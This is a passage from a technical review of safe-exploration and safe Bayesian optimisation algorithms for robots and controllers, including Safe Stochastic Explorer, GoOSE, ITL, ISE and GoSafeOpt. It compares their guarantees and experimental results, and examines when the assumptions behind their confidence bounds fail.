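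| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit | Average states explored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

GoOSE explored fewer states partly because a violation ended the run. Safe Stochastic Explorer had no violations in 80 independent trials, so its true violation rate under these conditions is probably below about 4%.

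The comparison shows that accounting for slips matters, but it is not a fair contest, because GoOSE's guarantee assumes that the robot never slips and here it slipped on 65% of its moves. The researchers who proposed Safe Stochastic Explorer also chose how to adapt GoOSE. They could have given it a one-cell margin around uncertified ground, since slips in this test never took the robot more than one cell off course. That would probably have prevented many of the violations. They also did not test any other method built for random movements, such as the one by Roderick and colleagues.

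The continuous tests were harder for Safe Stochastic Explorer. Each method made 425 runs with steps of 0.5 units. The landing point had a standard deviation of about 0.32 units in each direction, so slips were often large compared with the step.

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Adapted GoOSE, relaxed | 48.24% | 51.29% | 0.5% |
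| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.35% | 6.82% | 22.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.47% | 9.88% | 1.7% |

Even without relaxation, Safe Stochastic Explorer broke the limit in about one in 15 runs. Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations and failed attempts mainly to poor settings for the Gaussian process.

The last column gives the number of runs that neither reached the goal nor broke the limit, most of which presumably stalled. Relaxing the multiplier reduced this number from 97 to 7 and added 77 successes and 13 violations, or about one extra violation for every six extra successes.

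If reaching the goal counts as 1 and losing the robot as 0, relaxation is worthwhile in these tests when a stalled but intact robot is worth less than about 0.86. That might be true of a cheap delivery robot blocking a corridor, but a stalled Mars rover might be worth more because its operators could still use it for other work.

In further continuous tests, Shinde and colleagues raised the variance of the landing point in steps from 0.1 to 0.3 and tried three settings for the Gaussian process. As slipping increased, violations rose more slowly with Safe Stochastic Explorer than with GoOSE. But the unrelaxed version of Safe Stochastic Explorer became so cautious that it reached the goal only about as often as GoOSE. The relaxed version had the highest success rate and still broke the limit less often than either version of GoOSE.

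Two of the three settings used length scales fitted to dense measurements of the whole environment, including its hazards. A robot exploring unknown ground would not have these measurements. Even with them, the fitted length scales were too short and made the robot too cautious, so one of the settings used slightly longer ones.

In all the ground tests, the algorithm also used nearly correct information about how the robot slips. In the 425-run test, the assumed variance was 0.1025 and the true variance was 0.1. In the further tests, the authors adjusted the algorithm's assumption to match changes in the environment. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when a robot slips much more than its designer expected. For the safety tests in the grid version, the designer only needs a complete list of the cells where the robot could land, but the continuous version also requires the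 size of the slips.

A robot might be able to measure this as it moves. In *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026), a legged robot estimates at each footstep how firmly the ground resists its leg. From this it predicts how much it will slip and builds a map of slip, with an uncertainty at each point. It treats high slip as a hazard in itself, because it could get stuck. To use such a map with Safe Stochastic Explorer, a designer would still have to work out how slip affects where the robot ends up.

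### Pushing objects that might tip over

Shinde and colleagues also applied the continuous version to a robot arm that must reach across a shelf full of containers. The containers look identical but differ in mass and balance, so the arm can push some aside safely while others fall over. The algorithm does not model this physics and treats its effect on the arm's movement as random.

If the model stored readings by their position on the table, moving an object would make earlier readings misleading. The algorithm therefore uses a separate Gaussian process for each object and records the arm's position relative to that object. A reading taken 2 centimetres to the left of a container remains useful after the container has moved. Before each move, the algorithm uses the worst bound among all the objects.

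An object's tilt stays at zero until the arm touches it, so tilt alone cannot be used to predict contact. Safe Stochastic Explorer therefore adds a penalty that rises gradually to 5 as the arm approaches. The limit on the tilt plus the penalty is 23, which allows a tilt of up to 18° at contact.

In simulation, the objects were 20 centimetres tall and weighed between 0.25 and 5 kilograms. The arm moved in 1-centimetre steps and had to touch at least one object to reach the other side. The authors ran 55 trials with each method across 11 arrangements, all with the relaxed multiplier. The baseline used the same separate models for each object but did not account for random movements.

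| Method | Assumed standard deviation of movement | Reached the goal | Broke the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | None | 36.36% | 50.90% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, variance 0.000175 | 1.32 cm | 81.8% | 3.64% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, variance 0.0002 | 1.41 cm | 76.36% | 0% |

This comparison is more informative than the ones on the ground because simulated physics, rather than the Gaussian the algorithm assumed, determined how the arm and objects moved. The baseline also differed from the new method only in how it handled randomness. The large reduction in violations therefore suggests that allowing for random movement can help even when the assumed distribution is only approximate.

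The difference between the two noise settings is much less certain. The arm had two violations and 45 successes with the smaller assumed variance, and no violations and 42 successes with the larger one. A larger assumed variance should make the arm more cautious, and the results fit that, but they are too close to show how much the extra caution improved safety.

Safe Stochastic Explorer then controlled a real Franka Emika Panda arm that pushed Pringles cans with a spatula. The cans held different amounts of rock and packing foam, and a camera tracked how far each one tilted. In an easy arrangement with wide gaps and a harder one with the cans closer together, the arm reached the far side without tipping any can too far. A simple controller that moved straight towards the goal knocked cans over in both arrangements. This shows that the method can work on real hardware, but the comparison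 was with a controller that ignored safety, and two arrangements are too few to estimate a failure rate.

A crowded shelf would be harder still, because the method doesn't account for one object pushing another. A can that is safe to move by itself might knock over its neighbour. Objects that have moved can also block the arm's way back, even if it was clear when the arm moved in.

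## Choosing measurements by what they reveal about the target

GoOSE first ranks the uncertified points, then looks for a certified point where a measurement could certify one of them. A Gaussian process allows a more direct way to choose a measurement, because it describes how strongly any two points are correlated. A program can therefore calculate in advance how much each permitted measurement would reduce the uncertainty at the target. Jonas Hübotter and colleagues developed this idea in *Transductive Active Learning* (2024). In active learning, the learner chooses its own data, and "transductive" means that it chooses them to learn about particular points instead of the whole function.

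The learner has a set of points it may measure and a set of targets to learn about, and the targets may lie outside the first set. In safe optimisation, it may measure only certified points. Hübotter and colleagues also use this idea to select training images for an image classifier, where safety plays no part.

### How much one measurement reveals

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, averaged over the possible results. It is zero if the two are independent. For a single Gaussian target it depends only on the variance:

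information = ½·ln(variance before / variance after)

Suppose a target and a certified point both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, and the sensor's noise has a variance of s. After one reading at the certified point, the target's variance is

1 − r²/(1 + s)

With r = 0.8 and s = 1, the target's remaining variance is 0.68, so the reading provides 0.19 units of information. Four readings at the same point act like one reading with a quarter of the noise variance and leave a variance of 0.49. Sixteen leave 0.40. More readings there cannot bring the variance below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Hübotter and colleagues define irreducible uncertainty as the variance that would remain if the learner knew the function perfectly at every point it may measure.

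Their main rule, information-based transductive learning (ITL), measures the certified point x that maximises

I(values at the targets; reading at x)

where I is the mutual information, given all earlier readings. This can lead to a different choice from measuring the most uncertain point. In the next example, the target has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1.

| Certified point | Its own variance | Correlation with the target | Target's variance after a reading | Information |
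| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

If both points were expanders, SafeOpt would measure Q because Q's bounds are further apart. ITL measures P. ITL also accounts for noise that varies by location. If the noise variance at P were 2 instead of 0.1, a reading there would leave the target's variance at 0.87. SafeOpt's theory assumes equal noise everywhere, and a rule based only on uncertainty can keep returning to a point where the sensor works badly.

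A second rule, variance-based transductive learning (VTL), minimises the sum of the targets' variances. It selects the same measurement as ITL when there is one target, but can select a different one when there are several. Suppose nine of ten targets are almost identical, and the tenth is unrelated to them and slightly more uncertain. If the learner can measure any of the ten, ITL selects the tenth, because the other nine amount to little more than one unknown. VTL selects one of the nine, because measuring it reduces all nine variances.

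### Which points become targets

For safe optimisation, Hübotter and colleagues treat a point as a target if it could still be both safe and optimal. Its upper bound on q must be at least zero, and its upper bound on the objective f must be at least as high as the highest lower bound on f in the certified set. In this example, that lower bound is 1.0, at point A.

| Point | Bounds on q | Bounds on f | Certified? | Target? |
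| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | No, it cannot be the best |
| C | −0.4 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 2.0 | No | Yes |
| D | −0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.8 | No | No, it cannot be the best |
| E | −1.2 to −0.1 | 0.9 to 2.4 | No | No, it is unsafe |

The learner may measure A or B. B is not a target, but it may be the better choice if it reveals more about C. SafeOpt keeps separate lists of expanders and possible maximisers, whereas ITL uses one set of targets for both purposes. Only this set directs ITL towards a goal. If every certified point were a target and the noise were equal everywhere, ITL would measure the most uncertain certified point.

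In practice, the target set can be much less selective than the example suggests. The learner can never measure points just beyond the true limit of safety, so it often cannot tell whether they are safe or rule out that f is high there. These points remain targets and form a ring around the safe region. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that ITL then expands the certified set fairly evenly, much as SafeOpt does.

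They also tested a more selective version of ITL, which weights each target by its probability of being the safe optimum. It does this by drawing random functions from the model and using the best safe point of each as a target, a technique called Thompson sampling. Like GoOSE, it concentrates on promising regions. It found good solutions sooner than ordinary ITL in simple tasks, but later in tasks where expanding the certified set was difficult.

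### An earlier rule for learning whether a point is safe

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) had already used mutual information to choose safe measurements. Its algorithm, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), chooses measurements to determine whether points are safe, not to estimate the exact value of q. It compares every pair of a certified point x and any other point z, and selects the pair for which a measurement at x gives the most information about whether z is safe.

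If the model gives z a probability p of being unsafe, the uncertainty is

−p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.69, when p = 0.5, and approaches zero as the answer becomes clear. In the earlier example, a reading at P gives 0.38 units of information about the target's value, whatever the target's mean. Under the formula Bottero and colleagues use, the same reading gives about 0.21 units about whether the target is safe if the target's mean is exactly at the threshold, and 0.04 if the mean is two standard deviations from it.

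ISE therefore takes few readings to learn about points that are almost certainly unsafe. But it also gives low priority to points that are almost certainly safe, even if they have not yet been certified. A point whose mean is three standard deviations above zero has an uncertainty of only 0.01, yet with a multiplier of 6.6 the system is not allowed to go there. ISE takes readings about more doubtful points first, even if the task requires this one.

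The 2022 theorem guarantees that if the certified set stops growing and the model's mean stays bounded, the variance inside the set eventually falls below any chosen level. It does not guarantee that the set then contains everything the algorithm could have certified. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) proved this stronger result in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* and extended the algorithm to optimisation.

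The extended algorithm, ISE-BO, calculates how much information a reading at each certified point would give about the safety of some other point, and how much it would give about the highest safe value of f. It then measures where the larger of these two amounts is greatest. Both amounts have the same unit, so ISE-BO avoids SafeOpt's problem of comparing quantities in different units, such as degrees and newtons. However, the safety term does not depend on f, so ISE-BO can still use readings to certify regions that cannot contain the optimum.

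### Cost and guarantee compared with GoOSE

ITL certifies a point when l(x) ≥ 0 and needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a search for expanders. It can also identify readings that are useful for a target several expansions away, whereas GoOSE tests only what a reading could certify in one step. However, the published version of ITL does not check for a safe path to a point or back from it. It suits controller tuning, but a rover would need those checks.

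Each decision can require much more computation. With k targets and m certified points, the work for ITL grows as k³ + m². If half of a 50-by-50 grid is certified and the other half are targets, k³ is about 2 billion, compared with 1.6 million pairs for one round of GoOSE's expansion. VTL needs only one term for each pair of a certified point and a target, or 1.6 million here. ITL can also use a random sample of the targets, and with 100 of them k³ falls to a million. Even the full calculation would add little delay if each measurement is a therapy session, but it could be too slow for a controller that replans many times a second.

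The convergence guarantee has a different form too. For fixed sets of targets and measurable points, Hübotter and colleagues prove that after n readings the variance at each target is at most

irreducible variance + K·γ_A/√n

where K is a constant and γ_A is the most that n readings can reveal about the targets. γ_A can be much smaller than γ when there are few targets, so this bound, unlike GoOSE's, rewards a narrow goal.

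The theorem for safe optimisation retains little of that benefit. Its proof treats each period in which the certified set stays the same separately, and uses the ordinary γ for every period after the first. It also allows for one period per safe point, so the limit on the number of readings contains a factor of N + 1. SafeOpt's limit has the same factor, but N now counts all safe points.

With probability at least 1 − δ, ITL never measures an unsafe point and eventually finds one within ε of the best in its reachable safe set. This set is not the same as SafeOpt's or GoOSE's. A new point x joins it only if

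q(x) ≥ b·(η + ε)

where η is the irreducible standard deviation at x. In the first example η was 0.6, so with b = 3 and ε = 0.05, the target would need a true q of at least 1.95.

The convergence proof also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that other readings never make a reading more informative. This assumption can fail when the targets lie outside the certified set. Suppose a target has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two uncorrelated certified points. A noise-free reading at one point leaves 51% of the target's variance, but readings at both leave only 2%. A rule that looks one reading ahead can miss the value of such a pair. Hübotter and colleagues give a weaker convergence result, with a slower rate, for these cases. Safety does not depend on this assumption.

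### Objections to SafeOpt and GoOSE

Hübotter and colleagues object that a Lipschitz constant is usually unknown and that the same constant applies everywhere. Suppose q can fall by 0.5 per metre in one direction but only 0.05 in another. From a point with a lower bound of 0.9, the Lipschitz step certifies 1.8 metres in both directions, although 18 metres would be safe in the second. A Gaussian process can adapt to such differences as readings accumulate.

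This objection is strong against the algorithms as analyzed in their theorems, but weaker against the version of GoOSE that Turchetta and colleagues tested, which did not use a Lipschitz constant.

The Lipschitz step also cannot certify a point across an unsafe gap, because certifying a point 3 metres away means certifying everything on the straight line in between. Hübotter and colleagues demonstrated this on a function with three safe peaks, two of them partly certified at the start. ITL discovered the third peak within 100 readings, and SafeOpt did not. But the model already assumed a wave-shaped function, so readings at one peak revealed the height of the others. A version of SafeOpt that certifies directly from the bounds could in principle reach the third peak too.

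Another objection is that GoOSE may keep a target too long. An oracle that picks the point with the highest upper bound may propose a remote point simply because nothing is known about it. GoOSE may then have to reduce the gap to ε at every certified point before it can drop that target, whereas COAT-MPC can switch targets after any measurement.

### Tests on two synthetic tasks and a simulated quadcopter

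Hübotter and colleagues compared the rules on three tasks.

| Task | Set-up | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dimension | 500 points, with the same function as objective and safety function | 10 |
| Two dimensions | 2,500 points, with a safe "island" and the best view at its north-eastern side | 10 |
| Quadcopter | Four controller gains, each between 0 and 20 | 25 |

The simulated quadcopter had three seconds to fly to a point one metre higher and hover there, while staying at least half a metre above the ground. A grid with 2,000 values for each gain would have 16 trillion points, so the program picked one gain at random in each iteration and considered 2,000 values for it.

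The main comparison included ISE and three versions of SafeOpt. The first version estimated the Lipschitz constant from the model, the second received the true constant, and the third certified points directly from the bounds. ITL and VTL did at least as well as the best competitor in every task, and VTL did slightly better overall. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to VTL reducing the variance at individual points, which determines whether those points are certified.

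In the one-dimensional and quadcopter tasks, SafeOpt approached the optimum much more slowly than ITL, even with the true Lipschitz constant. SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant is the fairest comparison because it certifies points exactly as ITL does and differs only in what it measures. It failed in the one-dimensional task because it only took measurements that could immediately enlarge the certified set. ISE did worse in the two-dimensional task, where it kept expanding the set without regard to the objective.

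In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, GoOSE failed in the one-dimensional and quadcopter tasks, and did not always need fewer readings than SafeOpt. But they ran it with a Lipschitz constant and ranked points by their distance from the target instead of by a path. As they describe it, their version also extends its sets by only one step per update, while the original repeats the extension until the sets stop changing. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the original would have performed.

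ISE-BO did not beat ITL or VTL in any task. It did poorly in the one-dimensional task, where finding the optimum depended mainly on expanding the certified set, so its lack of direction probably doesn't fully explain its results.

ITL and VTL never broke the height limit in the quadcopter runs. Constrained expected improvement, which does not enforce safety, broke it in an average of 1.6 of its first 50 iterations. The researchers set the multiplier at 10, far more cautious than the roughly 1.4 to 3 used in most of the earlier experiments. ITL's safety here is due more to that setting and the certified set than to mutual information.

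A separate test without safety limits gives clearer evidence for choosing measurements with a target in mind. ITL and VTL reduced uncertainty at the targets faster than a rule that always measured the most uncertain point, and their advantage grew as the targets took up less of the domain.

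## GoSafeOpt: reaching safe regions that no certified path connects

If unsafe actions separate the certified set from the best action, no choice of measurements can certify a path between them. Suppose an engineer is tuning a robot arm that works close to a wall. A single number, the gain, sets how strongly the arm corrects its position. Gains from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 6 are safe, but any gain in between makes the arm hit the wall. The seed set contains only a gain of 1.

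| Gain | q | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | −0.5 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 90 |

Here q changes by 0.5 per unit of gain, so L = 0.5. A perfect measurement at gain 1 certifies everything within 0.5/0.5 = 1 unit, which extends the certified set to 2. A measurement at 1.5 gives q = 0.25 and also certifies gains only up to 2. Further measurements cannot extend the set, because the Lipschitz step cannot cross an unsafe gap.

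SafeOpt would settle at a gain of about 2, with a performance of 60. GoOSE, with gain 5 as its target, would measure towards 2, drop the target and settle there too. Prajapat and colleagues accept the same restriction for whole policies. A Gaussian process could certify gain 5 directly if its kernel assumed a repeating pattern, as in the three-peak test by Hübotter and colleagues, but an engineer would rarely have reason to assume one.

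*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that can cross such gaps. It relies on a computer being able to stop a trial of a robot controller partway, since the trial takes time. SafeOpt does not use this possibility and treats a violation as happening the moment the trial starts.

### Learning backups from earlier trials

GoSafeOpt alternates between a local and a global stage. The local stage runs SafeOpt and also records every state the system passes through. For the arm, a state is its position and velocity.

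Each recorded state comes with a backup controller. Suppose the arm completed a safe trial with gain 1, and two seconds after starting, it was 30 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.1 m/s. If the arm reaches exactly that state again, by any route, switching to gain 1 is safe because the arm will then move as it did before. A ten-second trial with 100 measurements per second therefore provides backups for 1,000 states without any extra experiments.

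When the local stage has finished, the global stage runs an uncertified controller. At every new measurement of the state, the computer looks for a backup that satisfies

l ≥ L_x·(d + r)

Here l is the lower bound on q for the backup controller's full trial, and L_x is a limit on how fast q can change with the state. d is the distance from the current state to one of the backup's recorded states, and r is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement. If no backup satisfies the condition, the computer switches to the one with the highest l − L_x·d.

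Suppose the only backup is gain 1, with l = 0.45, L_x = 1 and r = 0.1. The computer then takes three measurements in a row:

| d | L_x·(d + r) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.24 | 0.34 | Continue |
| 0.32 | 0.42 | Continue |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | Switch to gain 1 |

At the switch, the backup still has a margin of at least 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, because the condition held at the previous measurement with an allowance for one more movement of size r, and the state has moved no more than r since then. The same allowance covers the time between measurements.

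The trial can therefore be safe even though nobody has certified the controller. At each moment, the computer only needs to check that the system will stay safe until the next measurement and that a backup will still work then.

### What a trial can show

If the trial ends without a switch, the controller has kept the system safe throughout, so GoSafeOpt adds that controller to the certified set and starts a new local stage from it. In the example, a trial with gain 3 would probably end in a switch as the arm headed for the wall. Suppose a trial with gain 4.6 runs to the end. A perfect measurement there gives q = 0.3, which certifies gains from 4.0 to 5.2, so the local stage can then find the best gain, 5.

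A controller that triggers a switch may still be safe, since the arm may only have entered states for which the computer had no backup. GoSafeOpt sets the controller aside and records the state where it intervened. If later trials provide a backup for that state, GoSafeOpt can try the controller again.

The global stage always picks the uncertified controller whose safety is most uncertain, without considering its performance. In this respect GoSafeOpt is closer to boundary-driven exploration than to GoOSE. But the safety proof does not depend on this choice, so an oracle could propose promising controllers instead. The proof that GoSafeOpt eventually finds the optimum would then hold only if the oracle tried every relevant controller.

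GoSafeOpt can reach safe controllers that no certified path connects to the known safe ones. However, a new controller can complete its trial only if it keeps the system close to states that safe controllers have already visited. Sukhija and colleagues argue that good controllers often meet this condition in practice, because they tend to pass through similar states to other safe controllers.

The small car facing a ditch is a case where this fails. Every certified policy approaches the ditch at 3 m/s or less and brakes. If the car tried the jump, it would soon reach speeds it had never recorded, so the computer would switch to braking. Even if the computer had backups for higher speeds on the approach, it would have none for a car in mid-air. GoSafeOpt would keep the car safe but never discover the jump.

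### Why GoSafe needed a successor

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of switching to learned backups. It has an extra stage between the local and global ones, in which it starts the system from different states to find out which controllers are safe from each one. This stage provides more backups but requires many more experiments and a grid over the states. With 20 values per dimension, the grid has 8,000 states in three dimensions and 64 million in six. GoSafeOpt removes this stage and uses only the states that its ordinary trials visit.

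Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two gains on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole on its end. After 20 local trials and 100 trials from different starting states, the global stage found a second safe region. Most of the global stage's trials ended in a switch to a backup, but the pole never fell.

The best controller in the new region was only slightly better than the best one SafeOpt could reach. Constrained expected improvement found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but with 10 failures in the first run and 7 in the second. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed far more trials.

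### The guarantee and its extra assumptions

With probability at least 1 − δ, no GoSafeOpt trial breaks a safety limit, including trials that end in a switch. If the best safe controller is discoverable, the algorithm also finds one within ε of it after finitely many trials. When the best controller lies in a separate region, discoverable means that some controller in that region can complete a global trial and that the local stage can reach the best one from it.

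GoSafeOpt needs SafeOpt's assumptions, including a seed set and known limits on how fast q can change. It also needs several more:

- **Frequent measurements.** The designer must know r. If the arm's hand moves at up to 1 m/s, it covers 1 centimetre between measurements at 100 per second, but 10 centimetres at 10 per second. Noisy measurements of the state require a larger r.
- **A complete state.** The measured state must contain everything that affects what happens next. If a motor weakens as it heats up and the state leaves out its temperature, a backup recorded with a cold motor may fail with a hot one.
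- **Safety at each moment.** The function q must be the worst value reached during the trial, such as the smallest distance to the wall. It cannot be a total. If a motor may absorb 10 units of heat per trial, it can absorb 7 before the switch and another 6 under a backup that was safe when it ran alone.
- **A fixed starting state.** Every trial begins in the same known state, so someone or something has to reset the system. Sukhija and colleagues outline an extension to varying starts.

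Wendl and colleagues later addressed the problem of costs that add up. Their algorithm, SOOPER, runs an uncertified learned policy and keeps a cautious policy in reserve. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. The action can go ahead if the prediction is 5, which makes the total 9, but the cautious policy takes over if the prediction is 7, which makes it 11. The actual calculation gives later costs less weight.

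SOOPER's guarantee limits the expected cost of an episode, so an unlucky episode can still exceed the budget. The guarantee also requires a cautious policy that meets the budget under every plausible model of the system. In five repeated experiments with a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. It earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout training.

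### Tests on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda arm, first in simulation and then on the real machine. In simulation, they did 20 runs of 200 trials for each task. They used SafeOpt as the baseline for the first task and SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for tuning more settings, for the other two.

| Task | State variables | Tuned settings | Trials that broke a limit, GoSafeOpt | Trials that broke a limit, baseline |
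| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a point (simulated) | 6 | 2 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Follow a path (simulated) | 7 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a path near a wall (real arm) | 6 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

GoSafeOpt performed considerably better than the baseline in all three tasks. The first task gives the clearest evidence that it can cross gaps between safe regions, because the researchers had mapped the safe settings with a grid search and found two separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started, which had little room for improvement. GoSafeOpt reached the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value in the grid search, well inside the accuracy ε of 0.1.

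The violation rate of 0.1% is about four trials out of 4,000. All the violations occurred in the local stage, so the switching rule did not cause them. Sukhija and colleagues say that SafeOpt might have failed similarly if it had started in the second region.

In the second task, constrained expected improvement performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but had more than 15 unsafe trials per run on average.

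On the real arm, each method had three runs of 50 trials. The arm measured its state 250 times a second, and the computer checked for a backup 100 times a second. GoSafeOpt started with three gains at 60% of the manufacturer's values, raised two of them to 120%, and followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's controller. Since 120% was the highest value allowed, higher gains might have worked better.

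Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real arm had separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt may have found settings that SafeOptSwarm would also have certified after more trials. Finding them sooner would still be useful, since trials on real machines take time and wear out the hardware, but it is a different benefit from reaching a separate safe region.

The tested algorithm also differed from the one in the theorem. The researchers fixed the multiplier at 3 or 4, used a simplified switching rule, and chose its settings using a simulator and careful experiments on the arm. They moved to the global stage before the local stage had finished.

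GoSafeOpt's results depend on when it switches from local to global trials. In a small example with one setting and two safe regions, it improved faster when it switched after five local trials than after ten. With only one local trial before ten global ones, it got stuck with a poor controller, probably because it had too few backups to complete a trial in the better region.

### Tests on a walking robot

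Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, used GoSafeOpt to tune six controller gains on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The robot had 24 state variables, far too many for GoSafe's grid. Since the best gains depend on how the robot walks, the researchers added five numbers describing the gait to the model's inputs, so the model could learn about one gait from trials of another.

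On the real robot, the algorithm found gains for a trot and a crawl in 50 learning steps, without an unsafe trial. A trial counted as unsafe if the joints strayed too far from their intended positions and speeds. The algorithm also suggested reasonably good gains for two gaits it had never tried. In simulation, after learning the trot, this version learned the crawl better than SafeOpt or the original GoSafeOpt.

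The theorem's limit on the number of trials includes the square of the number of possible controllers as a factor. With 1,000 controllers, that factor is a million, so this limit, like the earlier ones, is of little use for planning.

### When nobody can stop the trial

GoSafeOpt cannot help when an action is over as soon as it begins, because a computer has no chance to intervene. A doctor cannot take back an injected drug if the patient reacts badly, and a rover can drive over the crater's rim in a single step.

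Being able to switch something off is not enough either. A doctor can stop a nerve-stimulation pattern at once, but if the first pulse causes pain, the harm comes before the measurement. A drug infusion is easier to interrupt, but the drug already in the blood keeps working, so the doctor would have to stop while that amount was still harmless. Wendl and colleagues criticise another method, MASE, for relying on an emergency stop that works in every state, which an aircraft in flight does not have.

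If nobody can interrupt the trial, the designer can still use evidence from elsewhere to add a safe action from the other region to the seed set. In the first example, an engineer might know from an identical arm that a gain of 4.5 is safe. A perfect measurement at that gain gives q = 0.25 and certifies gains from 4.0 to 5.0, so ordinary SafeOpt could then find the best gain.

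## When the assumptions behind a safety certificate are wrong

A guarantee of safety with probability at least 1 − δ accounts for random sensor noise, but not for a wrong model. The methods based on Gaussian processes all assume a kernel, a limit B on the size of q and a noise level, and some also assume a Lipschitz constant L. If any of these is wrong, the theorem no longer applies, and the real chance of an accident can be far above δ.

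### Why readings cannot confirm the assumptions

Suppose a perfect sensor reads q = 1 at two spots 10 metres apart, and the kernel is again the squared exponential with a length scale of 10 metres. Without noise, the multiplier b equals B. With B = 2, the lower bound halfway between the spots is about 0.75, so the rover is allowed to drive across, but with B = 12.1 the bound is about −1.

The difference comes from a possible pit between the two spots. A function that is 1 at both spots and −1 halfway between them has a norm of about 12.1, so choosing B = 2 rules out the pit in advance, even though the readings fit a pit as well as they fit flat ground.

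Readings can sometimes show that B is too small. Without noise, the smoothest function through the readings never has a larger norm than the true function, so if its norm exceeds B, the true function's norm does too. But no set of readings can show that B is large enough, and the surest way to refute B = 2 here is to take a reading in the pit.

A wrong kernel can be worse, because raising B may not help. For example, along a straight line, q might have a hump with the shape exp(−s²/2w²), where s is the distance from the hump's centre. Under the 10-metre kernel, the hump's norm is 1.1 if w is 8 metres, 2.4 if w is 7.1 metres, and infinite if w is 7 metres. Even when the norm is infinite, the bounds may hold, since some function with a finite norm lies very close to the hump, but the theorem no longer gives the probability that they do.

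Fiedler and colleagues point out that this mismatch can occur even when the designer has chosen the right type of kernel but the wrong length scale. In one of their tests, they gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, and it made unsafe measurements even though B matched the function's norm under the correct kernel.

### The multiplier in theory and in practice

With σ = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the GoOSE and SageMPC papers gives b = B + 0.4·√(20 + 1 + ln 20) ≈ B + 1.96. As noted earlier, this formula makes b too small when sensor noise is low. Jagdt and colleagues state a bound for ordinary Gaussian processes that avoids this problem and gives much larger values.

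| Formula | b if B = 1 | b if B = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoOSE and SageMPC papers | 2.96 | 11.96 |
| Bound stated by Jagdt and colleagues | up to 7.78 | up to 16.78 |

The second row says "up to" because that bound uses the information in the actual readings, which is at most γ.

In GoOSE's experiments, Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 3, which is just enough for B = 1 according to the first row and could be too low even for B = 0 according to the second. The functions in their optimisation tests also had much larger norms, typically about 14 on the line of 200 points and 25 on the 25-by-25 grid. This is because the squared norm of a function drawn from a Gaussian process, computed over the grid points only, equals the number of points on average.

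A value of 3 was still a defensible choice for those tests, because the functions were random draws from the model. Turchetta and colleagues say that this value ensures safety in practice and allows more efficient exploration than the theoretical one, but a real hillside is not a random draw from the model.

The papers' notation makes even the practical values uncertain. The SageMPC paper multiplies the standard deviation by √β and sets β = 3, so the multiplier is about 1.73 if the code follows the text and 3 if the code uses β itself. For a random draw, the chance that a single point lies below its lower bound is 4.2% at 1.73 standard deviations and 0.13% at 3. The GoOSE paper has a similar problem, because its confidence bounds use β while its theorem defines √β.

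### How often the bounds fail

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a multiplier of 2 fails when the bounds have to hold everywhere. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each function. On average, the function left its bounds in at least one place for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The readings covered only a quarter of the range the researchers checked, so many of these failures may have been in places without data.

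The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with that average. The bounds must therefore have failed almost every time for some functions and almost never for others. For a designer working with one of the functions where they almost always fail, the average understates how often the bounds will fail.

A wrong bound causes an accident only if it leads the system to an unsafe point. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The true norm was again 10, and δ was 1% wherever SafeOpt used a theoretical multiplier. Final performance is the value of the point the algorithm estimated to be best, scaled so that the safety limit is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

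| Setting | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

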